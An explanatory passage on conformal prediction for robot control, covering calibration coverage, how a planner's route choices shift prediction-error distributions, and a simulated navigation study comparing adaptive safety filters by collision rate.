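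In a test that also included measurement noise, the bound contained 92.3% of new error sequences, compared with the stated 90%. The pendulum met its constraints in 99% of 1,000 runs. This rate was higher because the target position was well inside the permitted region, so an unusually large error didn't necessarily break a constraint.

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. With 500 sequences, the true coverage for a given set typically varies by about 1.3 percentage points, so nearly half of all sets give slightly less than 90%. A designer who wants 95% confidence in at least 90% coverage can use roughly the 462nd score instead of the 451st. Very strict limits are still impractical, because a limit of one in a million needs at least 999,999 past runs before the method gives a finite margin.

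### When the agent changes the data

Simeone notes that standard conformal guarantees hold on average over observations, not for each one. Suppose a robot predicts where pedestrians will walk and draws a safety radius around each prediction. In its calibration data, eight-ninths of the encounters are in open corridors and the rest are at busy doorways. The radius is large enough 95% of the time in the corridors but only 50% of the time at the doorways, which averages to 90% over all encounters.

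The planner then uses this radius everywhere and finds shorter routes through doorways. If half of its encounters are now at doorways, coverage drops to 72.5%, because the robot's choices have changed which pedestrians it meets, even though their behavior is the same. If they also step aside or stop when the robot comes close, its predictions may get even worse.

Vogel and colleagues avoid this problem by using indirect feedback, which keeps the distribution of errors the same whatever the controller plans. When a robot moves among people, that distribution can change with the robot's plan. One response is to adjust the radius during the run, enlarging it when too many recent errors exceed it.

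Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Adaptive Risk-Certified Event-Triggered Replanning for Dynamic Navigation*, tested this on a simulated robot among 12 moving obstacles. Partway along the route, the prediction errors changed from small normal ones to heavy-tailed ones of up to 0.75 m. The results of 100 trials per method were:

| Method | Collisions | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filter without calibration | 97% | 0% |
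| Filter with adaptive radius and tail-risk limit | 12% | 9% |
| The same, replanning at regular intervals | 9% | 10% |
| The same, replanning when predicted risk is too high | 2% | 12% |

The adaptive methods are clearly safer, but two collisions in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate between 0.6% and 7%. In ten trials with a real robot and virtual obstacles, the last method had one collision, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 45%.

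These figures also can't be compared with a guaranteed collision rate, because Suganda and Hu prove a risk bound only for a fixed plan, given accurate risk estimates, and not for a robot that keeps replanning. Their simulated obstacles avoided one another but never reacted to the robot, so the experiments don't test what happens when the robot's movements change the behaviour it has to predict.
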